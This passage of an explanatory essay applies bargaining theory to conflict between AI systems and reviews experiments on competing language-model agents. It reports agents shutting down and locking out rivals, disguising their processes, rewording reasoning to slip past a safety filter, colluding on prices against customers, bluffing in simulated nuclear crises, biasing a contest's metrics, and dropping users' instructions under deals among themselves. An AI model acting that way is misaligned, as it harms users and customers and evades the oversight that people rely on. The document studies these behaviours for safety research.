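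These were hypothetical choices at even odds, and a war for control of the world's chips would be a much larger gamble, perhaps with a small chance of winning. The researchers also could not tell whether a cautious model disliked risk or just had little use for a larger prize. The distinction hardly matters for a single choice between a settlement and a war, because either would make an AI more willing to settle. It would matter if circumstances changed, because an AI that had little use for more chips today might want many more after finding a better way to use them.

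### Measuring what a split would waste

The waste from splitting is fairly easy to measure. Researchers could give AI agents the same projects on a whole cluster, on two separate parts of it, and in alternating turns, and record how much useful work each arrangement loses. They could then compare that loss with what agents destroy when they attack and defend similar clusters. If splitting or taking turns wasted less than fighting at every scale, the physical character of compute would not prevent a deal. The test projects should include some with deadlines, since those are the most likely to need a majority of the chips at once.

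Researchers could separate an agent's dislike of risk from its lack of use for a resource by first measuring how much work it will do for each additional GPU hour when it is certain to receive that hour, and then offering it gambles over the same hours. The hours should be real, and the agent should be able to use them for its own tasks. An agent that worked harder for its hundredth hour than for its tenth would be placing a rising value on additional hours. Such rising values rule out fixed divisions, so these are the agents for which a lottery would matter.

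Another experiment, based on Powell's argument, would have two agents draw lots for a cluster that only one can use, with the loser holding the passwords. If losers regularly handed over the passwords when they could have kept the cluster, AIs would have little reason to fight even over a truly indivisible asset. If they did not, the agents could still share most compute, energy and matter by quantity, but would have no safe way to settle who controls the weapons.

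## Agreeing on one division among many

Suppose two AIs know each other's strength, can keep any promise they make, and can divide what they dispute as finely as they like. Fearon's three explanations for war then don't apply, but the AIs still have to agree on one of the many divisions in the bargaining range, and each prefers a different one.

### How two careful AIs end up fighting

Suppose A and B are equally strong, and a fight over 100 units would use up 40 units of each side's resources. Each can expect 50 − 40 = 10 units from war, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 10. Each must choose one of two bargaining strategies before knowing the other's choice. An AI that makes a high demand commits itself to fighting if offered less than 70 units. A modest AI asks for half, but gives way to a rival that has committed itself to taking 70. This table lists A's result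 first.

| | B is modest | B demands 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A is modest | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A demands 70 | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

Let m be the probability A assigns to B being modest. A high demand gives A 70m + 10(1 − m) = 10 + 60m on average, and a modest one gives it 50m + 30(1 − m) = 30 + 20m. The high demand is better when m is above one half. If A and B each think the other is 60% likely to be modest, each expects 46 units from demanding 70 and 42 from being modest, so both demand 70 and they fight. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues more generally that a fight that turns out to be a waste for everyone can still have been worth risking beforehand.

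Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The ability to make binding agreements solves a prisoner's dilemma because both players can see that mutual cooperation beats what they would get without an agreement, but in Chicken they may disagree about what they would get without one. An AI that is 90% sure its rival will be modest expects 64 units from a high demand, so it would turn down a guaranteed even split. If its rival is equally confident, no agreement looks good to both.

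### Racing to commit first

If B learns that A has already bound itself to take 70 units, B gives way, because that leaves it with 30 units and fighting would leave it with 10. Each AI therefore wants to commit before the other does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to a game of Chicken in which the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but both crash if they throw out their wheels at the same time.

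One AI's commitment influences another only if the other learns of it before making its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either discovers that the demands are incompatible.

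AIs would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early, while it can still influence the others. Kokotajlo argues that being clever may not save an AI from this disaster, because it may make its commitments before it is clever in the relevant ways. Threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people, but they may be more common among AIs, because an AI might rewrite its own mind to make a vow unbreakable, which people can't do. Kokotajlo also suspects that AIs would worry less about their reputations, though he is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

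Commitments can be graded instead of all or nothing, as a reader of DiGiovanni's post on AI bargaining proposed. Under this proposal, an AI that wants 51 of 100 units destroys whatever its rival takes beyond 49, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own final share falls short of 51. If two such AIs start from an even split, each ends up with 47 units, so an overlap of 2 units between their demands wastes 6. Larger overlaps waste far more. Two demands for 60 leave each AI with 20, and two demands for 67 leave nothing.

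*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* at first claimed that a superintelligence could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had committed. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and was left hoping that AIs could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

### Fairness and precedent

Two AIs could avoid the race if one division stood out to both of them. Schelling's focal points can work this way for shares as well as for the limits of a war. If A and B are alike in every respect, an even split is the obvious choice. But if A has a 60% chance of winning, A might think 60–40 is the natural division because it matches the odds, while B still thinks an even split is natural. Their demands would then add up to 110 units even though neither is trying to cheat.

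More sophisticated ideas of fairness can clash too. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

These standards can lead to different divisions. Suppose A can use all 100 units, B can use at most 50, and a fight would leave both with nothing. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, which gives each AI 50 units (50 × 50 = 2,500). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two thirds, so A gets about 67 units and B about 33. If A insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B on its Nash share, their claims add up to about 117 units, more than the 100 available.

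Precedent may help parties who bargain with each other repeatedly to agree on a division. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) studies two players who divide a new surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand, and incompatible demands destroy that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached.

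In a single round of this game, no player in equilibrium commits to less than the whole surplus. A player would do better to stay flexible than to commit to its existing share or less. Once each knows that the other won't commit to so little, committing to a share between that and everything is pointless too. But when each division sets a precedent for the next, there are equilibria in which patient players commit to an equal split in almost every period, provided that they lose little by committing. Pei proves that such equilibria exist but doesn't show that players will find them. The result is also more relevant to AIs that share a power station's output every day than to AIs that divide the world's chips only once.

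### The 2026 model of AI bargaining

DiGiovanni's model, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in 2026, describes how AIs that can make binding commitments might arrive at their demands. It has two phases, before and after a moment called T.

1. Before T, each AI works towards choosing a program, which is a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. The program can respond to the other AI's program. An AI can choose its program all at once or in stages, for instance by first ruling out any share below half, or by handing the remaining decisions to a successor.
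2. During the same phase, each AI can open or close information channels, such as a server that both trust, through which it learns what the other has committed to. It can also spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit.
3. T is the first moment at which both AIs know which single program the other has committed to.
4. After T, the AIs report their demands and their plans in case of failure, as their programs direct. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If not, each carries out its plan, which may be to leave the resource alone or to fight.

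With a simple program, A might demand everything if it can prove that B's program would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half, fighting for it if necessary. The AIs in the model therefore have more options than always holding out or always giving in.

An AI may even want to close its information channel. Suppose A wants to commit to a sophisticated program but cannot yet do so credibly. B could use the delay to commit to a high demand, but this would benefit B only if A found out and gave way. By refusing to look, A removes B's reason to commit. The tactic is risky because B might be doing the same.

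The model leaves out private information and imperfectly credible commitments. DiGiovanni expects real AIs to have both, but doubts that they would change the conclusions about the most promising ways to prevent conflict. Leaving them out is useful because any fight in the model must then come from the demands themselves. But it probably also makes peace look easier than it would be, since an AI that is unsure of its rival's strength has another reason to gamble.

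The model also does not assume a Nash equilibrium, which would usually require each AI to have accurate beliefs about the other. DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”* that AIs can have reasons to stay uninformed. Suppose B could read A's program before choosing its own. B would then never get into a fight by mistake. But A can foresee that an AI that reads first is probably doing so in order to adapt, so A might write a program that demands 70 from a rival that read it and perhaps less from one that did not.

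With the numbers in the table, looking then gives B 30 units for certain. If B chooses a modest program without looking, it gets 50 if A is modest and 30 if A is not, so it never does worse than by looking. If B thinks A is more than 50% likely to be modest towards a rival that did not look, B expects to do better still by demanding 70. A may reason the same way, and if both demand 70, they fight.

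B could instead choose a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands would clash. But that encourages the same response from A, which gains by demanding more from any program that backs down.

Some writers hope that AIs could coordinate without exchanging information if they reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as a guide to the other's. If A were sure that B would choose as it did, it would expect them to get 50 units each if it were modest and 10 units each if it were not, so it would be modest. DiGiovanni doubts that most pairs of advanced AIs would be similar enough. Two AIs can accept the same theory of rational choice but model the dispute differently or notice different evidence. The hope seems most reasonable for copies of one model that have had similar experiences.

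Another objection is that advanced AIs would learn to predict each other from past behaviour. DiGiovanni answers that their past dealings may have involved much lower stakes, and that each AI will have changed its view of the others since then, so it is unclear what A should infer from B's record about how B would act in a dispute over everything. DiGiovanni claims only that great intelligence and perfect commitment do not rule out incompatible demands.

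### Making a clash less destructive

AIs that cannot be sure of choosing compatible demands could still try to limit the damage when their demands clash. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change made in advance to how a dispute will play out that leaves no party worse off, no matter how each would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert.

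Each country lets a commission decide whether to send an army to claim the desert. If both do, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. Both countries arm, because a country without an army would be at the mercy of a country with one. The parliaments do not know what their commissions will decide, and war is possible.

The parliaments can remove the danger of war without settling who should get the desert. They forbid their commissions to raise an army and require them to make any claim by sending only a leader. If both leaders claim the desert, no war follows and each country gets 1, but the parliaments tell the commissions to treat this outcome as worth −3. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same claims, and any conflicting claims lead to a harmless disagreement instead of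 a war. Each parliament makes its instructions conditional on the other's, much as in a program equilibrium, because otherwise one country could gain by arming.

The argument rests on two assumptions about the commissions: they never choose an option when another is better whatever the rival does, and they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The parliaments don't need to judge who would have won or what would be fair.

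A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose B threatens to wreck data centres worth 40 units to A unless A makes a concession, and B would lose 10 units by carrying out the threat. A could build a successor that also dislikes some harmless event, such as B broadcasting a particular signal, as much as it dislikes losing 40 units. If B would lose only 9 units by broadcasting the signal, it does better to threaten that instead, because the successor is just as likely to give in. If the successor refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses nothing it originally valued.

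B must believe that the successor really cares about the signal, or it will go back to threatening the data centres. Developers could also prevent the arrangement by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that forbids an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

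A third method is renegotiation, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) develops for AIs that do have beliefs about what their rivals will do. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over the values of a joint successor. One demands half, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, each AI makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash and both AIs have agreed to renegotiate, each tries to take over without using the device.

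AIs may disagree about which improvement to adopt. Suppose a harmless disagreement in the desert story could instead end with the first country getting the desert in peace. The first country would prefer that version and the second would prefer the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that this brings back part of the original problem, but point out that a party can accept whichever improvement the other proposes. In most such disputes every version removes the war, so even the party that accepts the other's proposal gains.

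### When a softer clash invites higher demands

In the 100-unit dispute, suppose A and B agree on rules of war that spare the power stations, so that a clash leaves each with 25 units instead of 10. If their demands stay the same, neither can end up worse off. For example, if each makes a high demand half the time, each would now average 43.75 units instead of 40.

But the softer clash also makes a high demand less risky. Demanding 70 now gives A 70m + 25(1 − m) = 25 + 45m, while being modest still gives it 30 + 20m. The high demand is now better when m is above 0.2, rather than 0.5. Suppose A and B each think the other is 40% likely to be modest. Under the old rules both were modest and got 50 units each, but under the new rules both demand 70 and get 25 each.

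The last two columns of this table show the equilibrium in which each AI chooses at random between a high and a modest demand, with probabilities that give the other AI the same expected payoff from either demand.

| Units a clash leaves each AI | Chance of a modest rival above which a high demand pays | How often they clash | Average result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 40 |
| 20 | 33% | 44% | 36.7 |
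| 25 | 20% | 64% | 34 |
| 30 | 0% | 100% | 30 |

In this equilibrium, each step that makes clashes less destructive leaves both AIs worse off, because they clash so much more often. Economists call this moral hazard, which is also why a driver with full insurance may take less care.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's instructions are meant to prevent this. If A and B each hand the decision to a successor that treats a clash as worth 10 units when it really leaves 25, the successor still makes a high demand only when m is above one half. But the AIs might then choose more aggressive successors, or make other commitments more freely, because they know a clash will be mild.

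The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that an AI's demands might have to meet before a rival would join such a scheme. Under participation independence, the AI demands the same whether or not its rival takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that its rival would not. An AI that always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% if it had expected a real war, meets the first condition but not the second. In the 100-unit example, only foreknowledge independence keeps the threshold at 50%.

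Renegotiation makes the issue more pressing. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that, under certain assumptions, each AI prefers to join a scheme that leaves it at least as well off as giving in completely to the other's demand. Here that would guarantee each AI 30 units in a clash, as in the table's last row, where a high demand carries no risk. One of their assumptions concerns how a rival that stays out of the scheme will behave. If A offers the softer outcome only to AIs that do not bargain harder against it, a rival that bargains harder would lose the benefit. But a rival might react to a cruder signal, such as whether A uses such schemes at all.

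The order in which an AI adopts a surrogate goal and settles its demands also matters. If it adopts the goal first, it will set its demands as an agent that doesn't want the threat carried out. If it settles its demands first, it can make them high, knowing that its successor, with different concerns, will face the threats.

### More than two AIs

DiGiovanni's model covers only two AIs at a time. With more of them, incompatible demands become more likely even if each AI is cautious. Suppose each AI makes a high demand one time in ten, independently of the others, and the resource can satisfy only one high demand. Demands then conflict 1% of the time with two AIs and 26% of the time with ten.

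Coalitions add another difficulty, like the one that kept the three groups of copies from settling on a treaty. Suppose any two of three equally strong AIs can defeat the third by using up 20 of the 100 units. The two winners would share the remaining 80, while an equal three-way division would give them only about 67 in total, so they gain by attacking. An equal division is stable only if defeating the third AI would use up at least a third of the resource.

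Reputation, which the model leaves out, could make war more or less likely. If A has bound itself to take 70 units, B loses 20 by fighting instead of giving way. But if a later rival hears of the fight and demands half instead of 70, B gains 20 in that dispute. With two or more such rivals to come, B gains more from later disputes than it loses by fighting A. A may foresee this and ask for less, but if it has already committed, the prospect of later disputes makes war more likely.

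In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), statistical agents built for multi-player bargaining games gained the most by making aggressive proposals, even though the other players often rejected them. A rejection in those games meant only a lost trade. AIs that learned to bargain under such conditions could keep making aggressive proposals in disputes where a rejection means war.

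A third AI, C, might also help the other two. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a scheme in which two parties sell a third, in advance, a claim to what they save by not fighting. In the 100-unit dispute, A and B could agree never to fight. If both demand 70, each keeps the 10 units that war would have left it, and C gets the other 80. If C expects both to demand 70 one time in four, its claim is worth 20 units, which A and B split equally. Each is then 10 units better off in every outcome, so neither has a stronger reason than before to make a high demand, and the average for each rises from 40 to 50.

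Payments between A and B alone could not do this, because the peaceful outcomes already use all 100 units. The scheme works only if A and B hand over the 80 units when they are due, and if C, which profits from a clash, has no way to influence them. A and B should also not learn the price before they bargain, because they could infer from it how likely C thinks a clash is. If no outsider will take the bet, two separate pairs of AIs can make the arrangement with each other, each pair promising the other whatever its own clash would have wasted.

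Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size of game. Allowing payments between the players made improvements more common and larger, but tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments let one player gain at the other's expense.

### Testing demands before and after

The moral hazard is the easiest part to test. Researchers could have AI agents play the 100-unit game for something they value, first with a clash that leaves each 10 units and then with one that leaves each 25, and count the high demands. They could then repeat the 25-unit version with successors that treat a clash as worth 10. If the softer clash led to more high demands when agents bargained for themselves but not when they bargained through successors, Oesterheld and Conitzer's method would be working as intended. The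 agents should know the rules beforehand and choose the successors themselves, because they might choose ones that demand more.

Another trial could pair agents from different developers in lopsided disputes, where several divisions could be considered fair, and test whether their demands clash more often than those of copies of one model. Researchers could also let each agent choose whether to read its rival's program, and let that program respond to the choice. If DiGiovanni's argument is right, many agents would decline. If they read the program and still got reasonable terms, the case for expecting clashes would be much weaker.

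Theorists have not yet established when an AI would want to join a safe Pareto improvement if its rival has committed first. The published proof assumes that both sides commit independently. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument does not need this assumption, but it has not yet checked this precisely. If the assumption is essential, AIs would have to agree on how to make a conflict less harmful before either made its first demand.

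## How present AI agents behave when they compete

AIs have not yet fought each other over the world's chips, so the nearest evidence comes from agents built on language models. These agents can run commands, edit files and message one another, and they sometimes need the same server, budget or deadline. They both sabotage one another and make truces. Many of their clashes begin with a misjudgment rather than any of Fearon's three causes.

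### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers assigned three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one Python program, which ran on a shared machine. One copy had to rewrite it in Go, another in Rust and the third in TypeScript, and at first none of them knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model they tested.

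With every model, the agents soon decided that someone was deliberately obstructing their work and began to sabotage one another. They shut down each other's software, locked each other out of the shared machine, and disguised their own programs as a rival's or as routine maintenance.

An episode counted as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. With Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, most episodes were settled within two hours. Mythos 5, the newest, reached a truce in 98% of its episodes.

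The fights began with misperception, which Blattman lists as a cause of war but Clifton's list of rational causes leaves out. Each agent's instructions were private information, but no agent had anything to gain by hiding them. Once the agents realised that their rivals were not hostile but following conflicting orders, many removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked a human to step in. Two misaligned AIs might make the same discovery but have no arbiter they both trust.

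Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and that more capable models can use force more quickly. In some episodes, an agent gave up its advantage and agreed to a truce after it had already won by force. Before a preventive war, the weaker side fears the opposite, that a stronger rival will press its advantage. But such a truce depends on the loser being able to recover. If the first strike had wrecked the loser's data centres, the winner would have had little to give back.

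### A contest in place of a fight

The agents still had a dispute after they understood one another, because only one version of the program could replace the original. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled it with a tournament. Each would produce a version in its own language, they would compare how well the versions performed, and the winner would take over the program. The tournament served the same purpose as Powell's lottery for an indivisible prize.

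The agent working in Rust saw that it could influence the result by choosing what to measure. It looked for criteria the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The dispute had moved from who should get the program to which test should decide that, and the agents could have failed to agree on a test too.

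An agent can push such an advantage only until the others expect to do better by fighting. Suppose the program is worth 100 units to each of three equally strong agents, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. Each then expects 100/3 − 10, or about 23 units, from a fight. All three still do better with a test that gives the Rust agent a 50% chance of winning and the others 25% each. If the Rust agent chooses criteria that raise its chance to 60%, the others have a 20% chance each and do better to fight. The limit is about 53% if the others can tell how biased the test is, and higher if the Rust agent can hide the bias.

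The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and handed the program over to the Rust agent. They kept to an arrangement the agents had made themselves, without an outside enforcer. This matters for bargaining theory because Powell objects to lotteries on the grounds that the loser has no reason to honour the result. In the example, a losing agent gets nothing if it concedes and 23 units if it goes back to fighting.

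The losing agents may have conceded because they keep agreements even at a loss, which would weaken Powell's objection. But they may also have cared more about ending a destructive conflict than about their languages, in which case conceding was the better choice for them. A misaligned AI giving up its only chance at the world's chips would have more to lose. Researchers could separate the two explanations by increasing what the loser has to give up and seeing when concessions stop. The concession also had a drawback for users, because two of the agents dropped their users' instructions under a deal the agents had negotiated among themselves.

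### Crowding and collusion

The experiment followed a similar but unplanned clash. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, describes copies of the model that were solving mathematics problems. A fault in the set-up sometimes started several copies in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many shut down the others' processes and tried to protect their own, for instance by disguising them or launching decoys. Some thought a safety filter was stopping them because of particular words in their reasoning, so they changed their vocabulary.

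Requests were scarce, but the agents' tasks did not conflict and they could easily have used separate folders. Misjudgment explains this fight better than any obstacle to a deal. Anthropic found only one such case while monitoring the model's internal use, so the case is evidence that agents can behave this way, but not that they often do.

Agents can also waste a shared resource without attacking anyone. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, they sent the system up to 30 automatic requests a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

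The agents could have shared the queue by taking turns, so indivisibility cannot explain why they flooded it. If each agent would have gained by flooding the queue even while the others held back, they faced a commitment problem. If each would have held back as long as the others did, they were stuck in a wasteful equilibrium when a better one existed. Either way, an extra request had almost no downside for its sender, and the other agents bore most of the harm.

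The agents' similarity made matters worse because they all tended to choose the same tactic. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, they also settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. This counts against the hope that copies will cooperate because they reason alike, since similarity helps only if the agents take it into account when they choose.

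AI agents cooperated more successfully at their customers' expense. Researchers put three to eight agents in a market where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

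The sellers' agreement was easier to keep than a treaty between rivals who might destroy each other, because the sellers met again every round, could see at once if someone undercut them, and could respond by cutting their own prices. Misaligned AIs that shared a power station's output day by day would be in a similar position to the sellers, and the people left out of their agreement would be in a similar position to the customers.

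### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where each agent acted for a different user and all the users drew on one resource. In one environment, the agents shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units in which developers sell language model use. In the others, they shared a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a project before a release.

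The researchers compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. The coordinator is much like the joint successor in a merger, because it knows what everyone wants and controls the whole resource. The difference in results therefore roughly measures what a group loses by keeping its agents separate. The comparison leaves out the hardest part of a merger, agreeing on how much weight each party's goals should get, because the researchers decided how to score the outcomes.

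This table compares coordinators with teams whose agents could message one another. The token and code figures are percentages of the best achievable result. The clinic figures come from scenarios where the facts arrived over several calls. They are the percentage of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient they displaced got a new one.

| Shared resource | Model | Team | Coordinator |
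|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Opus 5 | 30 | 64 |
| Token budget | Sonnet 5 | 12 | 32 |
| Code queue | Opus 5 | 81 | 92 |
| Code queue | Sonnet 5 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 70 | 85 |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 45 | 60 |

Teams that could not exchange messages did far worse with the token budget, reaching 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes about patients, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often without messages (81% of cases) than with them (about 70%).

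Much of the loss in the token environment came from agents that did nothing. When the team grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever took an action fell from 82% to 25%, and for Sonnet 5 it fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also spent tokens on jobs they never finished. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size, and when the researchers told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. These teams lost value because nobody set priorities, rather than because they failed to find a deal that every agent preferred to a fight.

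In a study by Paliskara and colleagues, some agents took resources by force. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. An AI judge decided what counted as consent, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human ones.

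Episodes with such takeovers usually had higher total scores than episodes of the same scenario without them. This conflicts with the bargaining model's assumption that fighting is wasteful. Stopping a job wastes the tokens already used on it, but the total score can rise if the rest of its budget goes to more valuable jobs. The user who loses the job is still worse off. If AIs could seize one another's chips with so little waste, the range of deals that both preferred to fighting would be very narrow.

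In the code queue, four agents each had a fix to add before the release, and there was not enough time to test them all. For any two fixes that a team added, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator. When the researchers gave Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority, the agents did better than the coordinator, even without a leader. The published order worked as a focal point, so the agents did not have to argue over whose fix mattered most. Two misaligned AIs, however, would have nobody whose ranking they both accepted.

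The group orders and bookings involved something like a commitment race. In each scenario, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of episodes, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. The final order honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had read it first, and 19% to 36% of the time when it had not.

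These agents committed early out of haste rather than to pressure a rival. The researchers reran failed episodes, blocking each order until the agent had read everything it had received. With this rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it.

In 58% of Opus 5 episodes and 53% of Sonnet 5 episodes, another AI judge flagged messages that made claims about people that the sender's information did not support. A rival that receives such a claim cannot easily tell whether it is a bluff, a mistake or the truth.

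### Attack or hold back

The experiments described so far allowed many kinds of cooperation, but *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduced conflict to a single choice. In each round, two agents separately decided whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The instructions ranked the outcomes for each agent from best to worst, without giving numbers: attacking a rival that held back, both holding back, both attacking, and holding back while the rival attacked. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

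Chupilkin then changed one condition at a time and ran 80 games of each version, 20 each with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

| Condition | Games that ended in war | Average number of peaceful rounds before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |

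These wars come from a commitment problem, since neither agent can bind itself not to strike first. A known final round makes the problem worse because nobody can punish an attack in that round. Each agent therefore expects an attack in the last round and has a reason to attack in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Messages reduced the number of wars even though they did not bind anyone. Reassurance from reading them cannot explain most of the reduction, because agents could read each other's messages only in later rounds, and nearly all of the wars in the first two conditions began in the first round. The agents attacked less often even before they had read anything, perhaps because the prospect of talking made them expect a longer and friendlier game. Most of the reduction is therefore not evidence against Fearon's argument that easily made announcements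 carry no information.

One attack is enough to start a war, so adding a third agent makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive. If agents attacked independently, at a rate that produced war in 65% of games between two, a third agent would raise the figure to about 79%. The effect of adding an agent was probably smaller than this, because the choices were not independent. About half of the wars in the basic game began with both agents attacking. The extra agent could still account for much of the rise to 81.3%.

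The agents in this game cannot make offers or divide anything, so it tests whether they trust each other rather than whether they can bargain. Chupilkin says later experiments could add unequal information and shifts in power, the conditions behind two of Fearon's three explanations for war.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Crisis games give the agents more choices and more chances to hide their intentions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model publicly signalled what it would do and privately chose an action, from surrender to full nuclear war. The action did not have to match the signal, so the models could bluff, and they did so without instructions to deceive.

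Payne also built private information into the game. The game occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told that model it was an accident, while its rival saw only the escalation. A model that explained the accident would face the difficulty Fearon described, because a model that had escalated on purpose could give the same excuse.

No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. When both sides had a record of doing what they signalled, conflict escalated faster. This fits Clifton's warning that more credible threats can lead to more fighting if the parties still disagree about who should give way.

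Deadlines changed how the models behaved. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to three quarters. GPT-5.2 seemed passive when it had unlimited time, but under a deadline it would use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Its position was then similar to that of a declining power before a preventive war, because waiting meant losing, although the threat came from the deadline and not from a rival that was growing stronger.

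The format may have encouraged the models to refuse concessions, because every game had a winner and a model that cares only about beating its opponent has little to gain from compromise. A model might also have refused because it expected one concession to invite further demands. The results do not distinguish between these motives.

Earlier models behaved similarly. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reviews a simulation in which eight AI-run nations chose from 27 actions, including negotiation and attack, during a two-week crisis. Every model tested escalated at first, even when the scenario began without an invasion or a cyberattack, and none de-escalated during a simulation.

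### Spotting lies and sharing facts

If AIs bluff, peace depends partly on whether their rivals can tell. Anthropic tested this by having an agent choose between options, such as two routes, based on reports from four scouts. Anthropic did not warn the agent that one scout would sometimes lie. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

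Newer models were better at this, which supports the optimists' view that capable AIs will detect deception. But the scouts followed a script, so the test did not measure whether newer models are also better at deceiving.

Private information can also persist when nobody wants to hide it. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or investment. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time. Agents either didn't share their own facts or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree. Two AIs could give each other full access to their records and still overlook the evidence that would have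 settled their dispute.

### Copies, borrowed goals and cheap fights

Most of these experiments used copies of one model. Payne's is the main exception, since 18 of the 21 games paired different models. Copies should find it easier than different models to work out why a rival is behaving as it is, so the truces between copies of Mythos 5 may overstate how readily AIs from different developers would make peace. But copies also tend to want the same thing at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents together on a programming project, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. This tendency to make the same choice helps if the agents need to agree on an obvious way to divide resources, but it causes trouble if they all try to use the same chip.

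The agents also got their goals from users. An agent that gives up on rewriting a program in Go is abandoning a user's assignment, not a goal of its own, and it may have learned in training that users prefer an unfinished job to a wrecked server. A misaligned AI that wanted compute for its own purposes might have no such reason to stop. Goals from users can also cause fights that agents would otherwise have no reason to start, as when three users give conflicting orders. Agents whose goals do not clash may join forces, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part, according to estimates by the research groups METR and Redwood Research cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026).

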